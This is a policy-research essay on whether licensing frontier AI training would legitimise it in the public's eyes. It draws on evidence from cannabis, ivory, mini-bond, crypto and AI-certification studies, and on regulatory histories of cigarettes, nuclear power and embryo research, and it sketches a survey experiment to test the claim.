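Belief that cannabis is harmful was falling everywhere, but it fell about nine percentage points further among these pupils in Washington. Washington's oldest pupils, aged about 17 to 18, showed no significant difference from those elsewhere, and neither did any age group in Colorado. Cerdá and colleagues suggest that Colorado's teenagers had already changed their minds, because the state had a large and visible medical cannabis industry before 2012. If so, legalisation would have had little further effect on their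 beliefs. The case of frontier AI may be more like Colorado's than Washington's, since companies were selling it openly long before anyone proposed a licence.

Even the Washington result is uncertain. The researchers' survey was designed to represent the whole country, so it covered only some of the state's schools. Dilley and colleagues (2019), a team that included Cerdá, used Washington's own much larger school survey and found that cannabis use had fallen among the two younger groups. Their study does not settle what pupils believed about harm, but it weakens the argument that a change in belief led more of them to use the drug.

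Research elsewhere also gives little support to that argument. Melchior and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of young people in several countries and found at most a small increase in cannabis use after recreational legalisation, and none after medical legalisation. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found no evidence in American school surveys from 1993 to 2021 that recreational laws encouraged teenagers to use cannabis. Across the United States, the share of pupils in their last year of school who saw great risk in regular use fell from about half in 2009 to about a third in 2015, while the share who used the drug barely changed.

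Medical cannabis laws may even have made some children more cautious. Keyes and colleagues (2016) studied American pupils between 1991 and 2014. After states passed such laws, 13- and 14-year-olds became more likely to think cannabis harmful and less likely to use it, while older pupils' views and use did not change. Perhaps the younger pupils took "medical" to mean that cannabis was for sick people, though the study could not test this. If so, a law's stated reason for allowing a drug could affect beliefs as much as the permission does.

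### The 2008 ivory sale

In 2008, four African countries got permission to sell about 100 tonnes of stockpiled tusks to China and Japan. International trade in ivory had been illegal since 1990, apart from one sale to Japan in 1999. Supporters hoped that legal ivory would undercut poachers. Critics feared that it would make buying ivory respectable again and give smugglers cover, since a customer or customs officer cannot easily tell a legal carving from an illegal one.

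Hsiang and Sekar (2016) concluded in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* that the critics were right. They used counts of dead elephants from sites in Africa and Asia, where rangers record whether poachers killed each animal. The proportion killed illegally jumped by about 66 per cent when the sale was announced, and they estimated that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent. They found no similar jump in natural deaths or in other possible causes, such as China's economic growth and its trade with Africa.

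Fiona Underwood, a statistician who had worked on the elephant data, disputed the analysis. Rangers find many carcasses at some sites and very few at others, and she objected that Hsiang and Sekar had given all sites equal weight. When she allowed for the number of carcasses, she saw poaching rise over several years with no sudden jump in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar defended their result in a published reply. The dispute matters because China was growing richer throughout this period, which could explain a gradual rise but not a sudden one.

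Even if the jump was real, it does not show that anyone's opinion of ivory changed, because nobody surveyed buyers before and after the announcement. Smugglers may have found it easier to pass off illegal ivory as legal, which would be a failure of enforcement rather than messaging. The case is a warning about partial legalisation, but only weak evidence that permitting something makes people see it as acceptable.

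### An authorised firm that sold unregulated bonds

London Capital & Finance sold "mini-bonds", which are loans that members of the public make to a company and usually cannot resell. It promised interest of up to about 8 per cent a year. When it collapsed in January 2019, some 11,600 people had about £237 million invested in it. A High Court judge later found that it had been a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

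The firm had been authorised by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) since 2016. The authorisation covered other services, such as advice on corporate finance, and the firm did not need permission to issue the bonds. But it could truthfully advertise itself as authorised and regulated by the FCA, and few savers would have known to ask which of its activities the FCA regulated.

Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal judge, led an independent inquiry that reported in 2020. She found that the FCA had paid too little attention to what the firm did outside its authorised business, which let the firm use its authorised status to sell risky products to inexperienced investors. Regulators call this kind of false reassurance a halo effect. The government set up a compensation scheme that it expected to cost about £120 million, and argued that the case was exceptional partly because the FCA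 had authorised the firm.

The case shows how a halo can arise, but not how large it was. Bondholders told the inquiry that the authorisation had reassured them, but they were looking back after a disaster and hoping for compensation. The high interest must have attracted many of them too. About 2,800 people invested some £46 million with Blackmore Bond, another mini-bond company that failed, although it was not authorised itself. An authorised firm had, however, approved its advertising.

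A licence to train a frontier model could create the same kind of halo. If a regulator licensed a training run after checking only that the model was secure against theft, the developer could truthfully call itself a licensed AI company while selling a medical chatbot that no official had tested. Customers who trusted the chatbot because of the licence would be making the same mistake as the bondholders.

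### Is crypto finance or gambling?

People still remembered such failures when Britain began to regulate crypto trading. In May 2023 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in *Regulating Crypto* that retail trading in "unbacked" cryptoassets such as Bitcoin, which have no asset or income behind them, be regulated as gambling rather than as a financial service. The committee feared that treating it as a financial service would create a halo effect, leading people to think trading was safer than it was, or that they had protection when they did not.

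Trading would still have needed a licence under the committee's approach, because gambling companies need them too. The committee thought that a gambling licence would reassure people less than a financial one, because everybody knows that gamblers lose money. On this view, what a licence signals depends partly on what else the same kind of authority licenses. People who know nothing about AI might likewise judge a training licence by whether the body that issued it is known for supervising nuclear reactors or for promoting industry.

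The government firmly rejected the recommendation in July 2023, saying that gambling rules would conflict with international standards, do little about problems such as market manipulation, and leave two regulators with overlapping duties. These are good reasons to prefer financial regulation, but they do not show that the committee was wrong about the halo. The government's main protection against it was advertising rules, which took effect that October and required sellers to warn customers that they could lose all their money. The government then went ahead with a full regime, due to start in October 2027, that will require crypto exchanges to have FCA authorisation.

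In the FCA's 2024 consumer survey, about a quarter of people who held no crypto said they would be more likely to buy it if it were regulated. This supports the committee's view, with some reservations. These people were predicting their own behaviour, and most of them may never buy any. Those who do may also have a good reason, because regulation should remove some of the frauds. The halo effect includes only confidence beyond the protection they actually get.

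The survey also found that around a third of people thought they could complain to the FCA if something went wrong, at a time when most crypto activity was still unregulated. This fits Roy's argument that people often assume laws exist before anyone has passed them. An official regime could therefore correct people's beliefs as well as mislead them, if it made clear how little protection they had. The share of British adults who owned crypto fell from about 12 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent in 2025, while the government was drafting its new rules. Prices and scandals also affect ownership, so the fall doesn't rule out a halo, but it makes a large one less likely.

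### What carries over to AI training

Many of the young adults who thought authorised e-cigarettes were safer still refused them because they disliked the flavour or did not want an addiction. Nobody buys a training run, so a person who decides that frontier training is safe has no comparable reason to go on opposing it. False reassurance could therefore affect support for a ban more than it affected interest in vaping. But most people would not have campaigned against frontier training anyway, and reassuring them would change little.

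Tobacco and cannabis users also take most of the risk themselves and can stop, whereas the public can't opt out of the danger from someone else's training run. People might therefore demand more than a licence before they relaxed, but none of these studies covered a risk that strangers impose.

The cannabis and ivory cases probably exaggerate how much a training licence would reassure people, because governments moved from a ban to permission in those cases, while most proposals for AI would move from no rule to a licence. E-cigarettes are a better match. La Capria and colleagues cite earlier research in which few people knew that the FDA regulated e-cigarettes, so the control group in the 2022 experiment may resemble a public that has not yet heard of any regulation. But the experiment did not compare a country that licenses e-cigarettes with one that leaves them unregulated.

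The investment cases apply most directly, because AI developers have investors. A household deciding whether to buy shares in a licensed developer would be much like someone reading an advertisement for a mini-bond. The professional funds that have paid for most frontier training are harder to mislead, and would mainly learn from a licence whether the company could keep operating.

Some people who wrongly trust a licence also find out sooner than others. The mini-bond investors found out when the firm stopped paying. If a regulator licensed a training run with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, it would most likely not cause one, and the public would then have more reason to trust the next licence.

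## Does regulating AI make people more accepting of it?

Researchers have tested whether people trust an AI system more when an auditor has certified it, and have asked people whether they think the law keeps AI safe. None of these studies told a randomly chosen group that a government had licensed a training run, so none directly tests the argument that licensing makes frontier training seem acceptable. Most concern finished products, and private bodies, not governments, issued the certificates.

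### Certification labels

A certification label shows customers that an auditor has checked a product against a list of criteria. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested one on 302 Swiss adults. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each case. The researchers then introduced a label that a Swiss non-profit foundation had developed, and asked participants to rate their trust again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

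Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. People also became more willing to use the AI, by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones. The gap in trust between the two kinds of use narrowed only from 17.3 to 14.8 points, and people still trusted labelled systems for high-stakes uses less than unlabelled ones for low-stakes uses.

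The study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from how the researchers asked their questions. Between the two ratings, they asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71 per cent said yes. Those participants might then have felt obliged to give a higher second rating.

The label also left out things people cared about. Its 35 criteria covered matters such as encryption and equal treatment of users, and only 55 per cent of participants agreed that it addressed their concerns. In separate interviews with 12 people, some pointed out that it did not show how often the AI was right, and warned that it could lead to "blind trust", which would be the halo effect that British MPs feared from financial regulation of crypto.

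*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did have control groups. In the first, 128 people imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Those who saw a label scored 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale of intention to use such systems (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.6). In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised the score by 2.2 points, and a label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

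The researchers recruited volunteers for both experiments through social media. For the third, they sought a representative British sample. Among these 846 people, the effect was only about half a point, and it did not clearly differ between high-stakes and low-stakes systems.

The third experiment also makes it harder to tell whether the label made one system look better or its absence made the other look worse. Everyone read that some AI systems had earned a label for trustworthiness, and the control group then read that theirs had not. De Almeida and colleagues also found evidence of the second effect: people who rated a labelled system trusted a different, unlabelled system less than people who had seen no labels did.

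A training licence could similarly improve its holder's reputation at the expense of companies without one, possibly including some whose models are too small to need a licence. If the licence only moved trust from one developer to another, the public would not become more accepting of frontier training as a whole.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker effect. Seals generally did not change people's trust in AI, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. People in the Swiss interviews wanted an issuer with no financial ties to the companies, but those interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) disagreed over whether a company could certify itself.

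A 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and other researchers measured both trust and support for a policy. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), giving citizens general information about ethical AI had little effect on either. People's existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better. A notice that a developer has a licence might likewise have little effect on people who already have a view of AI companies.

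Any reassurance may also disappear once people use the product. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises research in which a certified system that performed unreliably lost more trust than an uncertified one, because the certificate had raised expectations. Silly mistakes by a licensed developer's chatbot might likewise make people doubt the licence, even though such mistakes would be poor evidence about the dangers of training.

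### People who think AI is already well regulated

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. University researchers carried out the survey, and the accounting firm KPMG helped pay for it. The full results are in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025).

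People who thought the current rules were adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) and to approve of its use (0.64). Belief in the rules, together with confidence in the organisations that use AI, predicted trust far better than worry about the risks did.

This is weaker evidence that regulation reassures people than it looks, because the researchers did not vary the regulation. They randomly assigned only which use of AI, such as healthcare or hiring, each person was asked about. People who already trust AI may assume that the law is adequate. The measure of adequacy also overlaps with trust. One of its four statements was "There are enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable with the use of AI", and people who are comfortable with AI for any reason would tend to agree.

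Only 17 per cent of respondents knew of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, so most could not have been reacting to a real law. Yet 43 per cent thought the rules were adequate. Even if everyone who knew of a rule was satisfied with it, about a quarter of all respondents must have been satisfied with rules they had never heard of. This figure is approximate because the 43 per cent combines answers to four statements. The result supports Roy's argument that people assume laws exist without checking. A licensing law could do little to reassure people who already believed that somebody was checking AI, and they might learn from the debate over it that nobody had been.

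The researchers had asked similar questions in 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The European Union adopted its AI Act between the two surveys, but the share of Germans who thought the rules were adequate fell from 41 to 31 per cent. The average rating across the 17 countries did not change. Over the same period, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks dropped from 50 to 41 per cent, so growing worry may have hidden any reassurance from the new law. Many people may also have been unaware of the law. In the Czech Republic, which the Act also covers, only 5 per cent knew of any rule on AI.

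### Wanting rules and being reassured by them

Polls regularly find that people want governments to regulate AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70 per cent agreed that regulation was needed. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to what extent they agreed or disagreed that "AI requires regulation". Support was strong in all seven, and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

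Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants chose between pairs of invented policy proposals for AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so that they could measure how much each one affected participants' choices.

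When choosing between two proposals, people picked those that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points. Government authority and international rules each raised a proposal's chances by about 3 points. When people rated the proposals one by one, even those with less popular features scored above the middle of the scale, so most people seem to prefer almost any regulation to none.

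A licence with safety conditions would probably do well in such a test, since it combines government authority with a concern for safety. But its popularity would not show that it reassured anyone. People often support a rule because they are worried, and may be just as worried once they have it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. In the Melbourne survey, people who thought adequate rules already existed trusted AI more. Neither result shows whether introducing a rule makes worried people less worried.

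Support for regulation and reassurance from it may depend on different things. According to Lundgren and Tallberg, trust in government made no difference to whether people wanted AI regulated, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal reassured only people who trusted its issuer. People who distrust their government might therefore support a licensing law without being reassured by the licences.

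Some people may also want a licence only as a first step. The Future of Life Institute's figures imply that at least 37 per cent of its respondents wanted both robust regulation and a halt to superintelligence, and they might keep demanding the halt after getting the regulation.

Asking people how they would react can't settle the matter either. In the Melbourne survey, 84 per cent agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use. But the question makes regulation sound like a good thing, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing. Smokers' answers to a similar question about e-cigarettes did not match their reactions to the advertisements.

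Research on bans has mostly looked at how attitudes affect support for laws. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether perceived risk and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. The legitimation argument is the reverse, that passing a law would change people's attitudes.

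### An experiment that would test the claim

To test this, researchers could randomly assign each person to one of five groups. Every group would read the same short news story about a company that plans to train a model more capable than any before it, except that the sentences about the law would differ between groups.

| Group | What the story says about the law | What a comparison with the licence group would show |
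|---|---|---|
| No rule | The company may train the model without asking anyone | Whether a licence reassures people or alarms them when there would otherwise be no rule |
| Licence | A public authority has licensed the training run on safety conditions | – |
| Licence with a disclaimer | The same, but the authority states that the licence is not a finding of safety | Whether a plain warning removes false reassurance |
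| Moratorium | Nobody may train such a model until developers meet stated safety conditions | Whether people worry less under a licence than during a temporary halt |
| Ban | Nobody may train such a model | Whether people worry less under a licence than under a permanent prohibition |

The licence story would need to describe real conditions, because people might react differently to a strict licence and a weak one. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some that a general reader could understand, such as letting outside experts examine the model and avoiding large jumps in ability between model generations. Both licence groups should read the same conditions, so that only the disclaimer differs.

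Participants would then say how dangerous they thought the training was, whether it was morally right for the company to do it, and whether they wanted a stricter law. The researchers should ask separately about the danger of this training run and of frontier training in general, since a licence might reassure people about one company while alarming them about the industry.

Because no rule is stricter than a ban, the question about stricter law would be better if it asked everyone whether their country should have no rule, a licence, a moratorium or a ban. If the legitimation argument is right, fewer people in the licence group than in the no-rule group should choose a moratorium or a ban, and the licence group should also think the training less dangerous or less wrong. If they chose the licence but were as worried as the no-rule group, they might only be showing the common preference for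 existing rules. That preference could still weaken a campaign for a ban, but not because the licence had made training seem acceptable.

The researchers should ask the same people the same questions again some weeks later, without repeating the story, because an effect that lasted only ten minutes would matter little to politics. It would be wrong to let people believe a false story about their own government for weeks, so the researchers might set the story in an unnamed country or say from the start that it describes a possible law. Either choice would make the story less vivid and probably reduce its effect.

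### How many people would it need?

Suppose that half of the no-rule group think the training is acceptable, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 55 per cent in the licence group. They accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect if it is real (its "power"). In the standard formula, those two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is then:

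(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)²

= 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025

≈ 1,560

Five groups would need about 7,800 people in total. If a quarter of them ignored the follow-up survey, the researchers would have to start with about 10,400 to keep the same statistical power. They would need still more to guard against chance findings, because comparing the licence group with four others makes at least one such finding more likely. A common correction divides the 5 per cent risk among the four comparisons, which would mean about 2,220 people in each group even if nobody dropped out.

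That is much larger than the label experiments. If de Almeida and colleagues had split their biggest sample into two groups of 423 and asked a yes-or-no question, they could have reliably detected only changes of nearly 10 percentage points or more. A study of that size would probably miss a smaller effect on support for a ban, even though such an effect could decide a close vote.

A large sample would also make a negative result more useful. If the two groups of 1,560 gave the same answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. The researchers could then say that any effect of reading the story was probably smaller than 3.5 points, which a small study that found no difference could not show.

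### Investors, governments and months of argument

Even a very large survey of the public would be weak evidence about the people who have more influence over frontier training. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs put safety ahead of innovation less strongly than others did. If such people also react differently to licences, the population average could hide it. Influential groups such as fund managers would be hard to recruit in large numbers, and their survey answers may differ from what they do with their clients' money.

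Share prices would show what investors did after a licensing law passed. But a licensed company's shares might rise because the law kept out competitors, even if no investor thought its work was any safer. Foreign governments are even harder to study because only a few matter and researchers can't assign them to experimental groups. Researchers would have to read their laws and official statements, and interview officials who may not want to explain their reasons.

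The public would also experience a real licence differently from a story in a survey. A legislature might argue over the law for months, companies might advertise their licences, and protesters might make the news. If a vote on a licensing bill were approaching, researchers could capture some of this by surveying the same people several times before and after the vote, as Tankard and Paluck did around the ruling on same-sex marriage. They would have no control group, since everyone would be exposed to the same news, but they would measure reactions to a law that had passed.

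## Does a licence lead to stricter rules, or settle the question?

Surveys can measure how people react in the days or weeks after they hear that something has been permitted. But legislatures may take decades to revisit a law, and by then most of the people who passed it have left office. A licence to train frontier AI could block stricter rules over that period even if it never reassured anyone, because companies would invest relying on it and fight to keep it. It could also make stricter rules easier to introduce, because the government would already have inspectors, information and the power to refuse permission.

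### How a first law could close the subject

Dickens describes regulation fatigue as the reaction of someone who may still think AI is dangerous, but sees that rules already exist and asks why anyone needs more. He separates this from the simpler problem that campaigners who spend time on a weak law have less left for a strong one. He thinks this problem is small when a group merely issues a statement supporting a weak bill that isn't competing with a stronger one. It may be larger for a legislature, since a committee that has spent two years on a licensing law will not be eager to start again.

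Companies that hold licences have a more lasting reason to resist change. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the use of American airwaves, says that officials expected broadcasters to offer fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. Officials gradually weakened or dropped these expectations at the industry's request, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. This is one official's recollection, and radio licences are unusually valuable because their number is limited: nearby stations interfere with each other if they share a frequency, whereas a regulator could license any number of AI developers.

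Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that AI companies' lobbying for licences can be seen as capture. If the lobbying succeeded, they think, the companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. That dismissal might become more convincing over time, since only licensed companies would have any experience of training the most capable models. A captured regulator could make applications so demanding that no new company succeeded, while approving the next model from a company it knew well with little scrutiny.

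A permission is harder to withdraw once a company has spent money relying on it. Justice Douglas worried about this in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*, a case about an experimental reactor near Detroit. He pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act set no separate safety standard for construction permits. Once the reactor was finished and conformed to the Act, the owner would get an operating licence unless someone showed good cause to refuse it.

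Governments may also have to pay for changing their minds. In late 2010 Germany extended the operating lives of its nuclear power stations, then reversed the decision a few months later after the Fukushima disaster. Its Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the owners deserved compensation for some of what they had invested because of the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in total to settle their claims. The last German stations still closed in 2023, so the companies' reliance on the extension made the reversal more expensive but did not prevent it.

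Inaction does more harm in AI than in most fields, because a rule based on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. Narayanan and Kapoor note that between 2012 and 2019 it became 44 times cheaper to train an image-recognition model of the same quality. If better algorithms brought a similar fall in the computing power that frontier models need, a model that once took ten times the licensing threshold to train would no longer need a licence. The law would become looser without a vote if the legislature had tired of the subject and left the threshold unchanged.

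### How it could open the way

To enforce a ban on dangerous training, a government would need to know which companies had the chips and skills to do it. Licence applications would supply that information, and officials would get practice at judging it. Dickens likewise expects governments would need some form of monitoring before they could impose a ban.

A licensing authority can also become stricter without a new law. The Detroit reactor's owner repaired it after the partial meltdown of 1966 and restarted it in 1970, but in 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission refused to extend its licence and the plant closed. The company was short of money by then, so the refusal may only have hastened the closure. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the Commission's successor stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year while it worked out what to change.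 Without a licensing system, Congress would have had to pass an emergency law to impose the same pause.

Licence conditions could reveal frightening behaviour by AI systems before it led to disaster. Dickens hopes safety tests and whistleblower protections would do this. He expects less from mandatory incident reporting, because there may be no incidents to report until it is too late.

Lastly, people would get used to the idea that a developer needs permission before training a frontier model. After 20 years of licensing, politicians who wanted to abolish the requirement would have to make the case for doing so, whereas today that burden falls on those who want to introduce it. People's tendency to keep existing rules could therefore protect a licence from repeal, but it could also stop anyone from tightening it.

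### Small requests and small policies

In what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect, someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. In the best-known example, reported in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of the people who had received no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had already agreed to display a small sign about safe driving.

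Later researchers found much weaker effects. Dickens bases his doubts partly on a 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and others, which pooled the results of earlier studies. The results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite of the predicted effect. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found a correlation of only 0.17 between getting a small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, a correlation of that size would mean that about 58 per cent of those who had received a small request first agreed, compared with 42 per cent of the others.

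The effect appeared only when the request served a good cause, but the delay between the two requests made no difference. The meta-analysis found a similarly small effect for the opposite tactic, in which someone asks for a lot, is refused and then asks for less. This tactic worked only if the second request came soon after the first. Campaigners who demanded a ban in the hope of getting a licence would therefore have to ask for the licence soon after demanding the ban.

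*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct repetition of Freedman and Fraser's own experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes the effect to several psychological processes operating at once. People who grant a small favour may start to see themselves as helpful, or want to be consistent, but they may also resent the pressure. A legislator who voted for licensing might want to look consistent when a ban came up. But elections replace legislators, lobbyists pressure those who remain, and some may have voted for the mild law to avoid the strict one. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether a licensing law would lead to a ban.

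Experiments on support for public policies are more relevant, but their results also conflict. In one American experiment, 70 per cent of people backed a carbon tax when it was the only option. When they could also choose to enrol households in green electricity plans by default, a much weaker measure, only 55 per cent backed the tax. A later experiment found a similar effect among graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. The weaker measure no longer reduced support for the tax when the researchers explained how little it would achieve.

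This is close to what regulation fatigue predicts, but Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no such effect among about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Some participants rated mostly or only personal measures, such as changes in lifestyle, while others rated government policies. Both groups went on to support government action. The Americans in the other experiments chose between measures, as legislators do, whereas Ghasemi and colleagues' participants only read about them and rated them.

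Neither shows what happens once a law is in force. Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues (2019), in *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior*, followed 728 people in England from a month before shops began charging 5p for plastic bags in October 2015 until six months afterwards. Support for the charge rose among men and women and in every age and income group. People whose support had grown were also more likely to favour new charges on plastic bottles and packaging. That link may not be causal, since anyone who became more worried about plastic would tend to support all three charges. Shoppers had also learned that the charge was easy to live with, and the public would have no such experience of a rule about data centres.

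The evidence on governments is less encouraging. *Sequencing, spending, and symbolism* (Lilliestam, Eckardt and Bersalli, 2025) examined all 19 national carbon taxes that began too low to cut emissions noticeably, defined as below $25 a tonne in rich countries and $10 in others. Switzerland, France and Canada raised theirs above that level within five years. Finland, Iceland and Ireland took 9 to 21 years to turn theirs into serious climate measures. Twelve of the 19 taxes were still too low in 2023.

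Most of these governments adopted a carbon tax to raise revenue or to meet the expectations of international organisations, so they had little reason to increase it. Lilliestam and colleagues warn that countries may use their carbon tax as an excuse not to do more. But they did not compare these countries with similar ones that had no tax, so they cannot tell whether a low tax delayed a higher one. They also suggest that, once political conditions change, a government may be able to raise an existing tax faster than it could introduce a high one.

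A broader comparison gives more support to gradual tightening. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found that the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters consistently adopted a sequence of other climate policies before carbon pricing. This order is consistent with early policies making later ones easier to adopt, but governments may also simply start with the easiest policies.

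### Cigarettes, reactors and embryos

Three older risks have histories long enough to show what can follow a first law.

| Activity | Year | Change in the rules | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes (US) | 1965 | Congress requires a mild health warning on packets | Stricter |
| | 1970 | Congress bans advertisements on television and radio | Stricter |
| | 2009 | The FDA gains power over cigarettes, but may not ban them | Stricter |
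| Nuclear power (US) | 1954 | Congress lets companies own reactors under licence | Looser |
| | 1974 | Congress separates the regulator from the promotion of nuclear power | Stricter |
| | 1979–80 | The regulator pauses operating licences and adds safety requirements | Stricter |
| | 2024–25 | Congress and the president order faster licensing | Looser |
| Embryo research (UK) | 1990 | Parliament allows research only under licence and for up to 14 days | Stricter |
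| | 2001 | Parliament adds stem-cell research to the permitted purposes | Looser |
| | 2008 | Parliament allows licensed research on embryos that mix human and animal material | Looser |

The first American law on cigarette warnings was weaker than the rule it replaced. In 1964, months after the US surgeon general reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men, the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to warn of death from cancer on packets and in advertisements. The companies lobbied Congress, which instead required only a milder warning on packets and barred the Commission from requiring any in advertisements until mid-1969. Without that law, Americans would almost certainly have seen stronger warnings in more places, unless a court had struck down the Commission's rule.

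The law delayed stricter rules but did not end the argument. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42 per cent in 1965 to little more than a tenth. Earlier restrictions, as well as the evidence of harm to bystanders, may have made further restrictions more popular. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which support for smoke-free public places rose after Ireland banned smoking at work in 2004. In Britain, which first banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, there is still little sign that the public has tired of new restrictions. Buss, Shahab and colleagues found in *Exploring public support for novel tobacco and alcohol control policies* that all but one of the new measures they asked about between 2021 and 2023 had the support of more than half of the public.

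We can't learn much about licensing or bans from this history. Most of the tightening happened without licences, and for decades English shops needed no licence to sell cigarettes. No legislature was close to banning cigarettes in 1965, so the mild law cannot have kept campaigners from winning a ban.

**Nuclear power.** Before 1954, American law reserved reactors for the government, so the first licences relaxed a ban. Without them, companies could not have built nuclear power stations, but the government might have built some itself, as state-owned utilities did in Britain and France. We can be fairly confident that the United States would have had nuclear power either way, but it is much harder to say whether it would have had more without the licences.

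For its first 20 years, the authority that licensed nuclear reactors was also responsible for promoting the industry, and it granted licences readily. During that time, utilities ordered most of the reactors they would ever finish. They later cancelled more than 100 others. Tougher safety requirements had raised costs, but interest rates were also high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Economists still disagree about how much regulation contributed to the decline.

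A licence did not settle the question for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island either. Local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant after spending more than $5 billion on it. The federal regulator granted a full-power licence a few weeks later, but the plant never operated commercially.

**Embryo research.** British researchers began working on human embryos with only weak permission, as AI developers did with frontier training. No statute covered embryos outside the body when the first IVF baby was born in 1978. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended requiring scientists to have a licence and making it a crime to keep an embryo growing in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Around then, the first trace of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

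Parliament might well have banned embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned it, but opponents later stopped the bill by using up the time available for it. That year, medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that enforced the 14-day limit. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to let research continue under licences required by law.

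This history supports the legitimation argument better than the other two. The majority shifted from supporting a ban to supporting licensed research while a licensing system was in operation. But the two votes are hard to compare. The 1985 vote was held on a Friday, when many members are usually away, and only 304 voted. Just before the 1990 vote, doctors announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease, which gave members a practical reason to support the research. The licences and the 14-day limit probably helped to prevent a ban, but they may not have been decisive.

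A British ban might also have lasted. Germany has banned embryo research since 1990, although since 2002 it has let scientists import some embryonic stem cells from abroad. In both countries the first law largely settled whether the research could go ahead, with Britain allowing it and Germany prohibiting it.

Parliament has since widened the permitted purposes of British embryo research several times without changing the 14-day limit. For most of that period the limit did not restrict scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days. In late 2024 the authority that issues the licences recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can do. A limit on frontier training would face pressure to be raised from the start, because developers already want to train larger models.

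### What predicts tightening

Stricter rules seem to depend more on whether anyone outside the industry gains from them than on whether the first law is a licence. Non-smokers wanted clean air, and the people living near Shoreham wanted safety. In embryo research, patients who hoped for treatments wanted looser rules, and the embryos' defenders had already lost the main vote.

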